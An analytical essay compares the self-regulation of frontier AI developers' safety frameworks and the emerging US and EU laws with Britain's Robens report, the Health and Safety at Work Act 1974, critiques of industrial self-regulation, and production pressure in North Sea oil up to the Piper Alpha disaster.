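# Profit and safety at frontier AI companies, compared with critiques of industrial self-regulation

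## What self-regulation means in British safety law and at AI companies

Under industrial self-regulation, firms set, apply and check much of their own safety practice, with or without a legal duty behind it. This ranges from a company publishing a promise that nobody can enforce to a company having a statutory duty to keep people safe and choosing only how to meet it. In the latter case, state inspectors can enter the site and stop the work.

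OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, decide largely for themselves which abilities in a model count as dangerous, how to test for them and when a model is safe enough to release. They make these decisions while competing with one another for customers and capital. Britain has argued over similar self-regulation since 1972, when a government committee recommended more of it for safety at work. Critics replied that firms left to police themselves put production first, citing evidence from factories and later from the North Sea oil industry. Whether their criticism applies to AI depends partly on what self-regulation meant in each setting, and the British version involved much more law than the name suggests.

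### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

Around 1970, about 1,000 people died at work in Britain each year and half a million were injured. The death rate in factories had fallen a long way since the start of the century, but it showed no clear trend over the 1960s. In May 1970 Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, appointed a committee to review the whole system, chaired by Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who ran the National Coal Board, the state mining company. Ashton recalls in *Reflections on Robens* (2022) how controversial that choice was. In 1966 one of the Coal Board's waste tips had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. The official inquiry had sharply criticised both the Board and Robens.

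The central conclusion of the committee's 1972 report was that outside regulators could improve safety only so far, and that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system". In *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, Payne (2018) quoted that passage to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and enclosed the whole report.

The committee complained mainly that there was too much law. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules covered factories, mines, farms, explosives and other subjects, and Parliament had often added to them after a disaster. Many were obsolete, including rules from 1921 for a process for making lead compounds that nobody used any more. Ashton cites the committee's finding that regulations under the main factory and office Acts took five years on average to get from first draft to final text, and in one case fifteen. Yet about five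 million workers had no statutory protection.

Prescriptive rules of this sort lay down a method, such as a particular guard on a particular machine, and an employer complies by using it. The committee doubted that such rules addressed most accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors had monitored 140 building sites for six months and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents they recorded to clear breaches of regulations. Most of the rest came from working habits, untidy sites and human error, and the inspectors did not think that more regulations would have helped. This is good evidence that the existing rules did not address most accidents, but much weaker evidence that employers would have prevented them if left to themselves.

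Enforcement was just as scattered, with five government departments and seven inspectorates sharing the work in England. At Dudgeons Wharf in London, where contractors were demolishing old oil tanks, a factory inspector could not tell whether the rules for factories or those for construction applied, and referred the question to superiors. The site exploded two weeks later, before the question was settled. The committee did not blame the explosion on the legal confusion, but it thought inspectors should spend their time on hazards.

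Underneath all this lay a diagnosis. The committee held that the most important single reason for accidents at work was apathy, and that a mass of detailed rules fed it by teaching managers and workers to think of safety as the inspector's business. (Its remedy also assumed that employers and workers share an interest in safety, which critics soon disputed.)

The Robens report therefore proposed one Act, one national authority and one inspectorate. The Act would open with general duties on employers to provide safe premises, safe equipment, trained staff and proper supervision, and on employees to take care of themselves and others. Under an approach known as goal-setting regulation, more specific regulations would, wherever practicable, state the required result and leave the method to guidance that officials could revise quickly. The committee's example was the Asbestos Regulations of 1969,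 which required employers to keep workers from breathing dangerous amounts of dust, while a separate technical note from the inspectorate specified those amounts. The committee also wanted each firm to have a written safety policy, a director responsible for safety and well-trained supervisors.

Parliament was trying the opposite approach offshore at the same time, and the result supports at least the committee's criticism that prescriptive law is slow. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how an Act of 1971 called for detailed rules for oil and gas installations, which officials did not finish until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the largest fields had been producing for years.

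The committee wanted to keep inspectors but reduce prosecutions. In passages that Payne quotes, it called criminal proceedings a poor way to get a known hazard fixed early, and recommended keeping them for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents British unions, had told the committee that it did not accept a general duty of care in place of specific requirements. It had also asked for more inspectors and higher fines, a view that the committee seems to have dismissed quickly, according to the historian Christopher Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes. Even so, the TUC joined the main employers' body in pressing the government to legislate.

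The result was the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) describes as resting on an ideal of self-regulation by industry. Under the Act's central general duty, every employer must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees. A parallel duty protects members of the public whom the work might endanger.

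The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" is settled and goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble it would take to avert it, and excuses the employer only if that sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. So a firm must fit a cheap guard to a machine that could take off a hand, but need not rebuild a plant to remove a remote chance of a bruise. In a criminal trial, the employer has to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

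The Health and Safety Executive enforces the duty. Its inspectors can enter a workplace, order improvements, stop dangerous work and prosecute. It replaced six older bodies, according to the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system*. The Act also requires employers to write down their safety policy, but a written policy does not fulfil the general duty to keep people safe. Someone outside the firm can judge whether the employer has met that duty. The Act remains Britain's principal law on workplace health and safety, as Brodie (2025) notes in *Work and Health* in a review of a book subtitled *50 Years of Regulatory Failure*.

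### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar documents by March 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

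OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In simplified form, a Tier 1 model offers little more help than a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production process without human intervention. The line between tiers is called a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards.

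OpenAI evaluates a model before releasing it. It cannot reasonably ask novices to build weapons, so its tests measure proxies, and staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model may have crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule that out. A high score is inconclusive, so OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, or studies by outside evaluators. OpenAI calls its conclusion "a holistic judgment". The company has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold only because it could not show that the model was under it.

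A model above the threshold needs safeguards, which may include classifiers (automated filters that detect dangerous requests), monitoring after launch and human review of suspicious use. OpenAI then estimates the remaining risk. If the company considers that risk unacceptable, it commits not to deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. If it considers the risk acceptable, it records why.

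OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. For the rules on release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, a separate and older policy. In the April 2025 version of that policy, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process.

Much of this resembles what Robens recommended: a written policy, named responsibilities, systematic assessment of hazards, and methods that can change with the technology. But in Britain Parliament set the goal and a court can decide what was reasonably practicable, whereas OpenAI defines its own tiers, chooses most of its tests and decides how much remaining risk to accept.

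A developer can also rewrite its framework. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier, implied commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It also turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they made sense only if competitors adopted them too. It kept its existing protections and promised to publish regular risk reports. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, largely because of those reports, though they still thought Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" for now.

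### What the law requires in December 2026

For roughly their first two years, these frameworks were only promises. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It lists topics the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, but the developer decides the specifics. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

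New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar design, and its duties begin in January 2027. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both state laws as requiring a published safety framework and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic supported these laws but now thinks transparency is not enough. It wants the US government to have legal authority to block or deter a dangerous release, which it says goes beyond current law.

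The duty to comply with a framework may cover less than it seems to. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for its statutory obligations. A promise that appears only in a company's own policy is therefore probably still voluntary, and the companies have set out their more ambitious intentions in those policies.

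The European Union's AI Act requires more. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks (roughly, severe harm on a large scale), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

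A duty to mitigate systemic risk is a goal in Robens's sense, and the Commission now has some of the powers of an inspectorate. But under the code, each signatory defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, so the company helps to set the goal as well as choosing the means, although the Commission can challenge that level.

The US government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI). President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making industry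 self-regulation the official response to a series of AI safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start".

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration agreed on those reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, published by The Jerusalem Post). By December 31, 2026, each company is to set up an internal team to oversee the safety of its models and engage an outside auditor to do the same. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its controls and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire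 these auditors themselves, whereas a British safety inspector works for the state.

American law mostly requires a developer to publish a policy and follow it, but lets the developer choose what the policy contains. Under Britain's 1974 Act, an employer can fully follow its own policy and still break the law. The EU's regime falls between the two, and resembles the British model more in its duties and powers than in how it sets the acceptable level of risk.

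| Kind of self-regulation | What the law requires | What the firm decides | Who checks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary | Nothing specific | Whether to have a policy, what is in it and whether to keep to it | The firm, or an auditor it hires | AI frameworks from 2023 until the first laws took effect; the White House Accord |
| Voluntary in content, with a legal duty to publish | Publish a policy, follow it and report serious incidents | Thresholds, tests, safeguards and release | State authorities, mainly through published documents and incident reports | AI frameworks under SB 53 and, from January 2027, the RAISE Act |
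| Goal-setting law with inspectors | Achieve a stated safety result | The means | Inspectors who can stop the work, and the courts | The Robens model and the 1974 Act; the EU AI Act in part |

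## The claim that everyone has an interest in safety

The Robens committee wanted less law and more self-regulation because it thought firms already had good reasons to prevent accidents. It argued, roughly, that accidents cost employers money as well as hurting workers, so both want fewer of them. It blamed accidents on apathy and on firms organising safety badly. It thought more rules and prosecutions would cure neither fault and might deepen the apathy, so the state should mainly advise and encourage, and punish only the worst offenders.

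Critics have attacked every step of this since 1973. AI companies now make a similar argument about their customers and the public.

### What an accident costs the employer

The copy of the committee's report that Payne supplied contains some cost figures from the time. Makers of soap, candles and edible fats put the cost of an accident that kept a worker off the job at between £50 and £350. The shipbuilding industry's training board estimated that accidents cost its members £9 million a year. The committee hoped that employers who saw such sums on the balance sheet would manage accidents as they managed everything else, and it had met firms that did. One held monthly safety meetings in every department and paid new staff a bonus for passing a safety test. Its accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's.

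These sums do not show that preventing accidents saves employers money. A ventilation system costing £5,000 (an invented figure) would have to prevent at least 15 accidents at £350 each, or 100 at £50, before the employer got the money back. Only some equipment would prevent that many. The Chief Inspector of Factories wrote in 1967 that precautions for bulk stores of dangerous materials often cost many thousands of pounds, while the risks were often extremely remote.

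The committee also knew that employers did not bear the full cost of accidents. When a worker died, the employer lost output only until it hired a replacement, but the country lost the worker permanently. Taxpayers paid most of the medical costs. Employers paid into the state's injury insurance fund at a flat rate, however careful they were, and witnesses repeatedly told the committee that insurance weakened the incentive to prevent accidents. The committee liked the West German approach, in which insurers charged more to firms with very bad records and gave rebates to those with very good ones.

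One remark in the report is especially hard to reconcile with the view that safety pays. The committee wrote that progressive employers recognised that an industry should raise its standards collectively, "so that progress is not impeded by fear of unfair competitive advantage". A firm has that fear only if it thinks a less careful rival can undercut it.

Later critics made the same point. Whyte's doctoral thesis, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (1999), which sides firmly with the critics, cites Codrington and Henley's 1981 argument that managers ultimately decide on precautions by asking what they can afford without disturbing profitable production. In 1996 Cutler and James criticised a Health and Safety Executive study for treating good safety practice as always cost-effective. If it were, inspectors would need to do little more than inform employers of this.

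A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend. Some accidents cost a firm more than preventing them would, and a firm that never adds up the cost will overlook those savings. But this gives a firm no financial reason to prevent accidents that would cost it less than prevention.

### What employers and workers each want

The committee wrote that employers and workers had "a greater natural identity of interest" on safety than on most other matters, and it saw no legitimate scope for bargaining about safety. Patrick Kinnersly, a critic writing at the time, called the idea of a natural identity of interest "a dangerous myth" (quoted in Sirrs). The legal scholar Robert Baldwin later described the committee's view of rules and enforcement as almost starry-eyed.

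The committee was right in one sense, since hardly any employer wants a worker to lose a hand. The conflict is over what to give up to prevent it. If running a press 10% slower would halve the injuries, the operator, whose hand is at risk, may want to slow it down, while the owner, who would lose a tenth of the output, may not. An operator whose pay depends on output may also be torn between safety and earnings.

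The committee's own hearings exposed such a disagreement. The TUC wanted the law to oblige employers to accept safety representatives and joint safety committees wherever unions asked for them. The main employers' body, the Confederation of British Industry, wanted both to remain voluntary. The committee settled on a general duty to consult workers, and admitted that nobody could strictly enforce it.

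Parliament later gave unions statutory safety representatives, and Beaumont and colleagues surveyed 51 workplaces about the resulting committees. Whyte reports that managers and workers' representatives both thought the committees broadly effective, which is decent evidence for the Robens view that the two sides could cooperate. But the committees served as places to consult, and management generally kept decisions involving large sums of money.

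### Apathy or production

The committee concluded that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy". Critics have often read this as blaming the victim, which is a little unfair because, as Sirrs points out, the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. It told employers to examine their own attitudes first, and warned that good intentions in the boardroom were useless if managers lower down thought only about production.

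*Safety or profit*, by the sociologists Nichols and Armstrong (1973), is the best-known test of the apathy thesis. The committee had said that the best managements needed no persuasion or pressure, so Nichols and Armstrong chose a factory where apathy should have been rare. It had what they called "one of the most progressive managements in the country", and its motto was "Safety before Production". They examined five accidents there, partly through the workers' accounts.

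In all five accidents, the men were trying to keep production going or to restart it. They had to make up any lost output, foremen pressed them not to stop, and their bonus depended on production targets. Nichols and Armstrong concluded that the men took risks because of these pressures, not out of indifference.

The study explains in detail why these men took these risks, and it shows persuasively that apathy was a poor explanation, even at a firm that took safety seriously. But five accidents in one factory cannot show what causes most accidents in Britain, and it is unsurprising that factory workers get hurt while producing things, since they spend most of the day doing that. The study is also weaker evidence against the committee's other diagnosis, bad organisation. The firm's motto never reached the foremen and its bonus rewarded the opposite, which looks very much like the gap between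 boardroom and shop floor that the committee had described. The disagreement is about whether managers who also have output targets will close that gap without outside pressure.

In 1973 Anthony Woolf, a solicitor, made a different argument against the apathy thesis, that nearly all accidents were the inevitable result of unsafe systems of work, which employers could make safe through planning, training and supervision. Woolf's evidence was a survey of 2,000 accidents that the National Institute of Industrial Psychology had published the year before. Whyte summarises its findings: the more work people did, the more accidents they had; each task carried its own risks, which changed with the details of the task; and workers learned to avoid those risks with experience, but the skill faded when they spent time on other jobs.

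This fits poorly with apathy as a general attitude, because a worker's attitude does not change with the details of a task. But it is compatible with the committee's finding that few accidents on building sites involved a breach of regulations. A site can comply with every specific rule and still have a dangerous system of work. Woolf concluded that almost every accident breached the employer's general duty under common law (law made by judges). The committee's proposals would make this duty statutory, but Woolf expected employers to keep escaping punishment unless the government also enlarged the inspectorate and made it stricter.

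### Encouragement and enforcement

Enforcement was weak before 1974. *Safety or Profit*, Housden's (1974) review of Nichols and Armstrong's pamphlet in a socialist journal, reports that less than 1% of accidents led to a prosecution and that the average fine was about £40. On those figures, an employer's expected fine for an accident was less than 40 pence. Housden was sympathetic to the pamphlet but complained that it had few suggestions for how workers could organise to protect themselves.

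The committee agreed that the available penalties were too small to have much effect, particularly on larger firms, and concluded that Britain should rely less on the criminal courts. The critics concluded instead that Britain had never properly tried using them.

In reply, a speaker defending the report in the House of Lords pointed out that there were only 638 factory inspectors (Hansard, *Safety and Health at Work*). The Chief Inspector, John Plumbe, had argued in 1970 that stationing an inspector at every works was as unthinkable as making every fifth car a police car. He also feared that rigid prosecution would lower standards by stopping firms from asking inspectors for advice.

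The committee still recommended outside enforcement, with inspectors able to order improvements and stop dangerous work. The British Safety Council says this system led to fewer fines but also less complacency, because employers began to act before an inspector arrived.

Encouragement alone had a poor record, however. The government had been urging firms to set up safety committees since 1927, yet in 1961 the Chief Inspector complained that too many still had no safety organisation at all. The number of factories with joint committees rose from 5,826 to 9,487 between 1966 and 1969, but the Robens committee itself noted that this followed political initiatives and talk of legislation. In *A failure of voluntarism*, Beaumont and Leopold (1982) judged the voluntary effort a failure overall.

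*Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (1988), by Sandra Dawson and colleagues, was the first comprehensive assessment of the new system. They carried out case studies of the chemical, construction and retail industries, and examined the bodies that enforced the law. According to Whyte, they concluded that self-regulation works only if regulators have enough resources and enforce the law strictly, and that a general government policy of deregulation makes it work less well. They also concluded, Whyte writes, that the published accident statistics pointed to failure, which was clearest in sectors with small firms, subcontracting, low pay, weak unions and drives for productivity.

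Dawson and colleagues gave some weight to apathy. They found that unless someone forces the subject on them, "many people will simply not think about safety at all" until a death or serious injury briefly reminds them. Robens had feared that too much outside enforcement would encourage this inattention, but Dawson and colleagues thought that holding people to account cured it. Their study is fairly strong evidence that self-regulation depends on enforcement, but weaker evidence that prescriptive rules would have done better, since lax enforcement undermines those too.

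Steve Tombs and David Whyte, whose 1999 thesis Tombs supervised, take the argument further. According to Sirrs, they believe the Robens philosophy provided a blueprint for the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s. A system that relies on cooperation between government, employers and unions stops working when one of them drops out, for example when budget cuts leave the Health and Safety Executive unable to enforce the law properly. The duties remain law, but fewer employers have reason to expect an inspection. Their argument is that self-regulation decays over time, and a government could in principle respond by funding the inspectors.

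Critics have generally asked for that and more. *Health & safety at work* proposes more inspections, tougher enforcement and easier private prosecutions, and would let workers' representatives stop a job when danger is serious and imminent.

### The fall in deaths since 1974

Defenders of the 1974 Act can point to the fall in deaths at work, from more than 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to around a tenth of that. Chris Payne, who heads the safety examination board NEBOSH, gives these figures in *Let's never stop being 'starry eyed' about safety and health* (2022) and credits the Robens report for the fall. Ashton and three other retired senior officials of the Health and Safety Executive also start from the position that outcomes have improved since 1974.

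How much of this fall is due to the Act depends on what would have happened without it. The factory death rate had already dropped by about three-quarters in sixty years, from an average of 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s. If all deaths at work had kept falling at that pace from 1974, 1,000 a year would have become roughly 340 by 2022 without a new law. But the committee saw no clear trend during the 1960s and suspected that progress had reached a plateau. If it was right and the plateau would have lasted, the entire fall is due to the reforms and whatever else changed after 1974.

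The critics mainly answer that employment moved out of dangerous industries. Mines and quarries employed about 345,000 people when the committee reported, and Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015. Such a shift can greatly reduce deaths even if no workplace becomes safer. If a million people work in heavy industry, where 20 in every 100,000 die at work each year, and another million work in offices, where 1 in 100,000 does, there are 210 deaths a year. If 800,000 of the heavy industry workers move to offices, the total drops to 58.

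Comparing death rates within the same industries over time would answer that objection, at least roughly. It would not isolate the effect of self-regulation, because the Act also gave inspectors new powers and extended protection to millions of people whom no earlier safety law had covered. Sirrs puts their number at about 8 million, while the committee estimated 5 million. Defenders of Robens and advocates of tougher law can therefore both claim the result.

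Dawson's team reported worsening figures in 1988, and Payne was looking back from 2022, by which time the system could have improved, so the two do not contradict each other. Counts of fatal accidents also leave out most deaths from occupational disease. The committee knew of 112 deaths from asbestosis in 1968 alone, and warned that the official statistics were of little help in spotting new hazards because such diseases take so long to appear.

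The fall in deaths at work rules out the most pessimistic prediction, that a goal-setting law with a large element of self-regulation would make them rise steadily. But it does not show that firms would have done as well without the inspectors.

### Safety as a selling point for AI

In the AI industry, the idea that companies and the public share an interest in safety usually appears as a "race to the top", a phrase Anthropic has used for its own strategy. If customers prefer safer models and talented staff prefer safer employers, a developer gains by being safer than its rivals. The rivals then have to catch up, which raises the standard across the industry.

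Some companies have clearly imitated Anthropic, since eleven others had followed it in adopting safety frameworks by March 2026. But California and the EU had imposed legal duties by then, so it is unclear from the count how many companies were responding to customers. Publishing a policy is also a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

Customers can reward safety when they suffer the harm themselves, notice it, can trace it to the model they use and can switch to another developer's model. For example, an online retailer might use an AI agent for 10,000 maintenance jobs a month on its order database. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.) If the agent deletes something important once in every 5,000 jobs, and each mistake costs the retailer $20,000, the mistakes cost $40,000 a month. A rival model that makes half as many mistakes would save the retailer $20,000 a month,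 so the retailer should be willing to pay up to that much more for it. The developer of the safer model can then charge for its safety work, and the other developer has a reason to copy it, so the race to the top is quite plausible for harms like this.

The claim holds less well when customers can't see the danger. The Robens committee heard about a laundry where a factory inspector had pointed out a defective spin-dryer. The owner moved the machine to a self-service launderette, which fell outside the safety Acts because it had no employees. The machine then very seriously injured two children. Customers had no way to compare launderettes for hidden faults in their spin-dryers. A business buying an AI model is better informed, but it will struggle to judge a failure that occurs once in ten million uses.

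Customers have little incentive to demand safety when the harm falls on outsiders. For example, a retailer that uses a model gains almost nothing from a filter that stops the model from helping a novice make a biological weapon, and loses a little whenever the filter blocks a harmless question. A customer who wants the weapon would pay to avoid the filter. The people an attack would kill may never have bought anything from the developer.

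Suppose the filter costs the developer $20 million a year in computing and lost sales, and reduces the annual chance of an attack that does $100 billion of damage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Its expected benefit to society is $50 million a year, which is more than it costs. But if the developer could lose at most $10 billion from lawsuits and lost business, its own expected benefit is only $5 million a year, so a company that considered only its own finances would leave the filter out. This is the committee's distinction between an employer's costs and the nation's costs.

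Developers do use filters of this kind, and OpenAI's framework provides for them above its capability thresholds. So something other than ordinary customers' buying decisions must motivate developers, such as conviction, law, or fear of what a disaster would do to the company and the whole industry.

Staff may push a developer towards caution. Researchers can see test results that customers never see, they are hard to replace, and many of them care about harm to outsiders. That gives them more influence than most factory workers had in 1973. But they may also hold shares and want their own model released, which puts them in a position somewhat like that of the men in Nichols and Armstrong's factory, whose bonus depended on output. The strength of staff pressure for caution probably varies a good deal from company to company.

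The committee did not rely on shared interests to protect outsiders. It cited incidents such as a September 1970 fire at a liquefied gas depot in a built-up part of London, which sent burning containers flying into nearby houses. Although it wanted less detailed law almost everywhere else, it recommended direct central control of highly dangerous substances, with licences for the most hazardous sites. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction by calling for government power over dangerous releases.

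## Production pressure in North Sea oil

The Robens committee wanted direct central control of the most hazardous workplaces. Offshore oil platforms are among the most hazardous, because the crew eat and sleep a short walk from oil and gas under high pressure. But Britain kept platforms largely outside the 1974 reforms and left their safety to the ministry that wanted the oil. Critics said the ministry put speed ahead of lives. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform and killed 167 people, more than any other offshore oil accident. A public inquiry examined the operator's decisions in enough detail to assess how much production pressure contributed to the disaster.

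### Pressure and override

Production pressure is pressure from output targets, deadlines or costs on decisions that affect safety. Nearly every business has some, so finding it after an accident proves little. Override is a narrower and more serious charge. To prove it, a critic has to show that a firm knew of a hazard, had a safeguard available, and omitted or relaxed that safeguard because of time or cost. The same test can be applied to an AI company that releases a model early.

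The reason a company neglected a safeguard is usually the hardest thing to establish. In a 2018 speech Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, described the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open. Other ships in the fleet had done the same, and their captains had asked for warning lights. Managers ashore ignored the requests and mocked them. After the sinking the company fitted the lights to its remaining ships within days. The company had known of the hazard and left out an available safeguard, but lights that could be fitted so quickly can't have cost much, so complacency explains the refusal better than money does.

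"Available" also has to mean roughly what British law means by "reasonably practicable", because a firm can nearly always make a workplace slightly safer by spending more. In *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment*, Kemp and Acheampong (2020) consider a measure that costs £20,000 per offshore worker and lowers each worker's risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 workers, the industry would pay £200 million to prevent one death. A firm that refused would be leaving a known hazard in place because of cost, but most people would call that defensible, since £200 million could save far more lives elsewhere. If the same measure cost £20 per worker, or £200,000 for each death prevented, refusing it would be an override.

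### Carson and the political economy of speed

W. G. Carson, who had earlier studied the enforcement of factory law, published *The Other Price of Britain's Oil* in 1982, six years before the Piper Alpha disaster. Carson argued that the state and the oil companies shared an interest in extracting North Sea oil as fast as possible, and that this "political economy of speed" had held back safety.

The argument starts from the government's need for money. Britain ran large trade deficits in the 1970s, and in 1976 it had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund. Oil from its own waters would cut the import bill and bring in tax revenue. But the state had neither the capital nor the skills to develop the fields itself, so it depended on multinational companies, many of them American. This gave it good reason to avoid anything that might slow the companies down or send them elsewhere. Whyte,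 who builds on Carson's work, adds that ministers were reluctant to limit the rate of extraction and taxed the oil lightly.

Safety law was weak from the start. When Parliament opened the seabed to exploration in 1964, officials copied the licence terms almost word for word from 1935 onshore rules. Paterson, citing Carson, attributes this and other shortcuts to the government's wish to profit as quickly as possible. The licence required companies to follow the minister's safety instructions, and the minister simply told them to follow the Institute of Petroleum's code of practice. The code had no legal force. If a company ignored it, the minister's only sanction was apparently to revoke its licence, which would have been far out of proportion to most breaches.

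In December 1965 BP's drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank and 13 men died. The inquiry recommended a statutory code with credible penalties, but the first substantive offshore health and safety regulations did not appear until 1976. Officials later admitted that they had prepared even those "hurriedly". The Piper field began producing oil also in 1976, less than four years after its discovery.

Carson turned last to the regulator, the Department of Energy's Petroleum Engineering Division, which both licensed exploration and production and inspected safety. When the government extended the main duty of the 1974 Act offshore in 1977, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) handed the inspections to this division under an agency agreement. A committee under the engineer J. H. Burgoyne reviewed the system after a blowout in Norwegian waters and left the division in charge. Two members dissented, warning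 of the "possibility of shared values and membership of closed groups" between the regulator and the industry. In Carson's account, officials negotiated each rule with companies whose support they needed, which slowed rulemaking and made enforcement lenient.

Carson also saw oil companies making the same two arguments as nineteenth-century factory owners, who had said that enforcement would ruin the economy and that only people who understood the machinery could regulate it.

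The delays and the department's double role are documented, but it is harder to show that the hurry for oil caused them. Onshore regulations also took five years on average to write, as the Robens committee had complained, and Paterson stresses that officials knew far less than the companies about a technology that kept changing. Some of the delay would probably have happened without any rush. But officials' ignorance does not explain why the government kept safety in the department responsible for production after it had created the HSE. In the United States, a single agency also promoted offshore drilling, collected the revenue and regulated safety until 2010, when the government split it up after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Two governments that earned money from oil chose the same arrangement, which gives Carson's argument some support.

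### How dangerous the work was

Carson put the risk of being killed at work offshore at about eleven times that in construction, nearly nine times that in mining and nearly six times that in quarrying. Carson also warned that the official statistics did not cover the whole industry and did not match the figures for onshore industries.

Both problems can greatly change a death rate. In an invented example, the official figures record 10 deaths a year among 10,000 workers, a rate of 100 per 100,000. If they leave out five deaths on supply boats, the rate should be 150. If they also count only the people on the platforms on an average day, and another 10,000 are at home between shifts, the rate should be 75. Carson thought the gaps were themselves revealing, since they came from a regulatory system put together piecemeal while the government attended to other things.

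The British Medical Association reached a similar conclusion about the danger. It found that from January to September 1975, oil workers had ten times the coal miner's risk of death and more than double that of fishermen, who had the next most dangerous job. The University of Glasgow's *Working offshore* reports these findings, along with a death rate of 1% among divers, which was 33 times the miner's rate and 220 times the factory worker's. Those ratios imply roughly 300 deaths per 100,000 oil workers and about 4.5 per 100,000 factory workers. The factory figure matches the official one for the 1960s, so the baseline looks sound. Nine months is a short period, and one bad accident could have moved the result, but even if the true rate for oil workers were half as high, they would still have faced five times the miner's risk.

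Although the sea and new technology were partly to blame, Carson found that many offshore accidents had ordinary causes: poor maintenance, bad communication, weak supervision, a lack of basic precautions and shortcuts taken under pressure. Onshore employers already knew how to deal with most of these problems.

Carson later acknowledged that the book's warning was easy to dismiss because no platform disaster had yet happened in British waters.

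### The night of 6 July 1988

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, which stood about 110 miles from Aberdeen at the hub of a pipeline network linking several platforms. On 3 July the crew took the gas treatment unit out of service for maintenance that Occidental had planned months earlier, and ran the platform in a different mode in the meantime (Sylvester-Evans, 1990). The maintenance included inspecting safety valves.

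The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses Cullen's 1990 report, describes what went wrong next. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a mixture of light, very flammable liquids such as propane and butane. One was out of use for repair. Technicians had also removed its relief valve, which protects the pipework from excess pressure, and loosely fitted a metal plate over the opening. They had not finished by the end of the shift and nobody wanted to work overtime, so the supervisor suspended the job until morning.

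A permit-to-work system is meant to make maintenance safe. Each job has a written permit, and nobody may restart the equipment until the people responsible have signed the permit off. On Piper Alpha, the pump and its valve had separate permits with no cross-reference between them, and staff probably filed them in different places. The supervisor returned the valve permit to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the shift handover, the outgoing crew mentioned the pump but not the valve.

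Later that evening the working pump failed. The night crew needed the spare to keep producing. They found only the permit for the pump repair and started the spare. Condensate escaped around the plate and exploded at about 10 p.m. The blast knocked down a wall, started a large oil fire and disabled the platform's emergency systems.

The disaster became much worse when the gas pipelines burst. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the fire broke open the line from Tartan, a platform run by Texaco, at 10.20, releasing about three tonnes of gas per second. A second line burst at 10.50, and the explosion killed two of a rescue boat's three crew and the six men they had just pulled from the water. The line to Claymore, another Occidental platform, burst at about 11.20.

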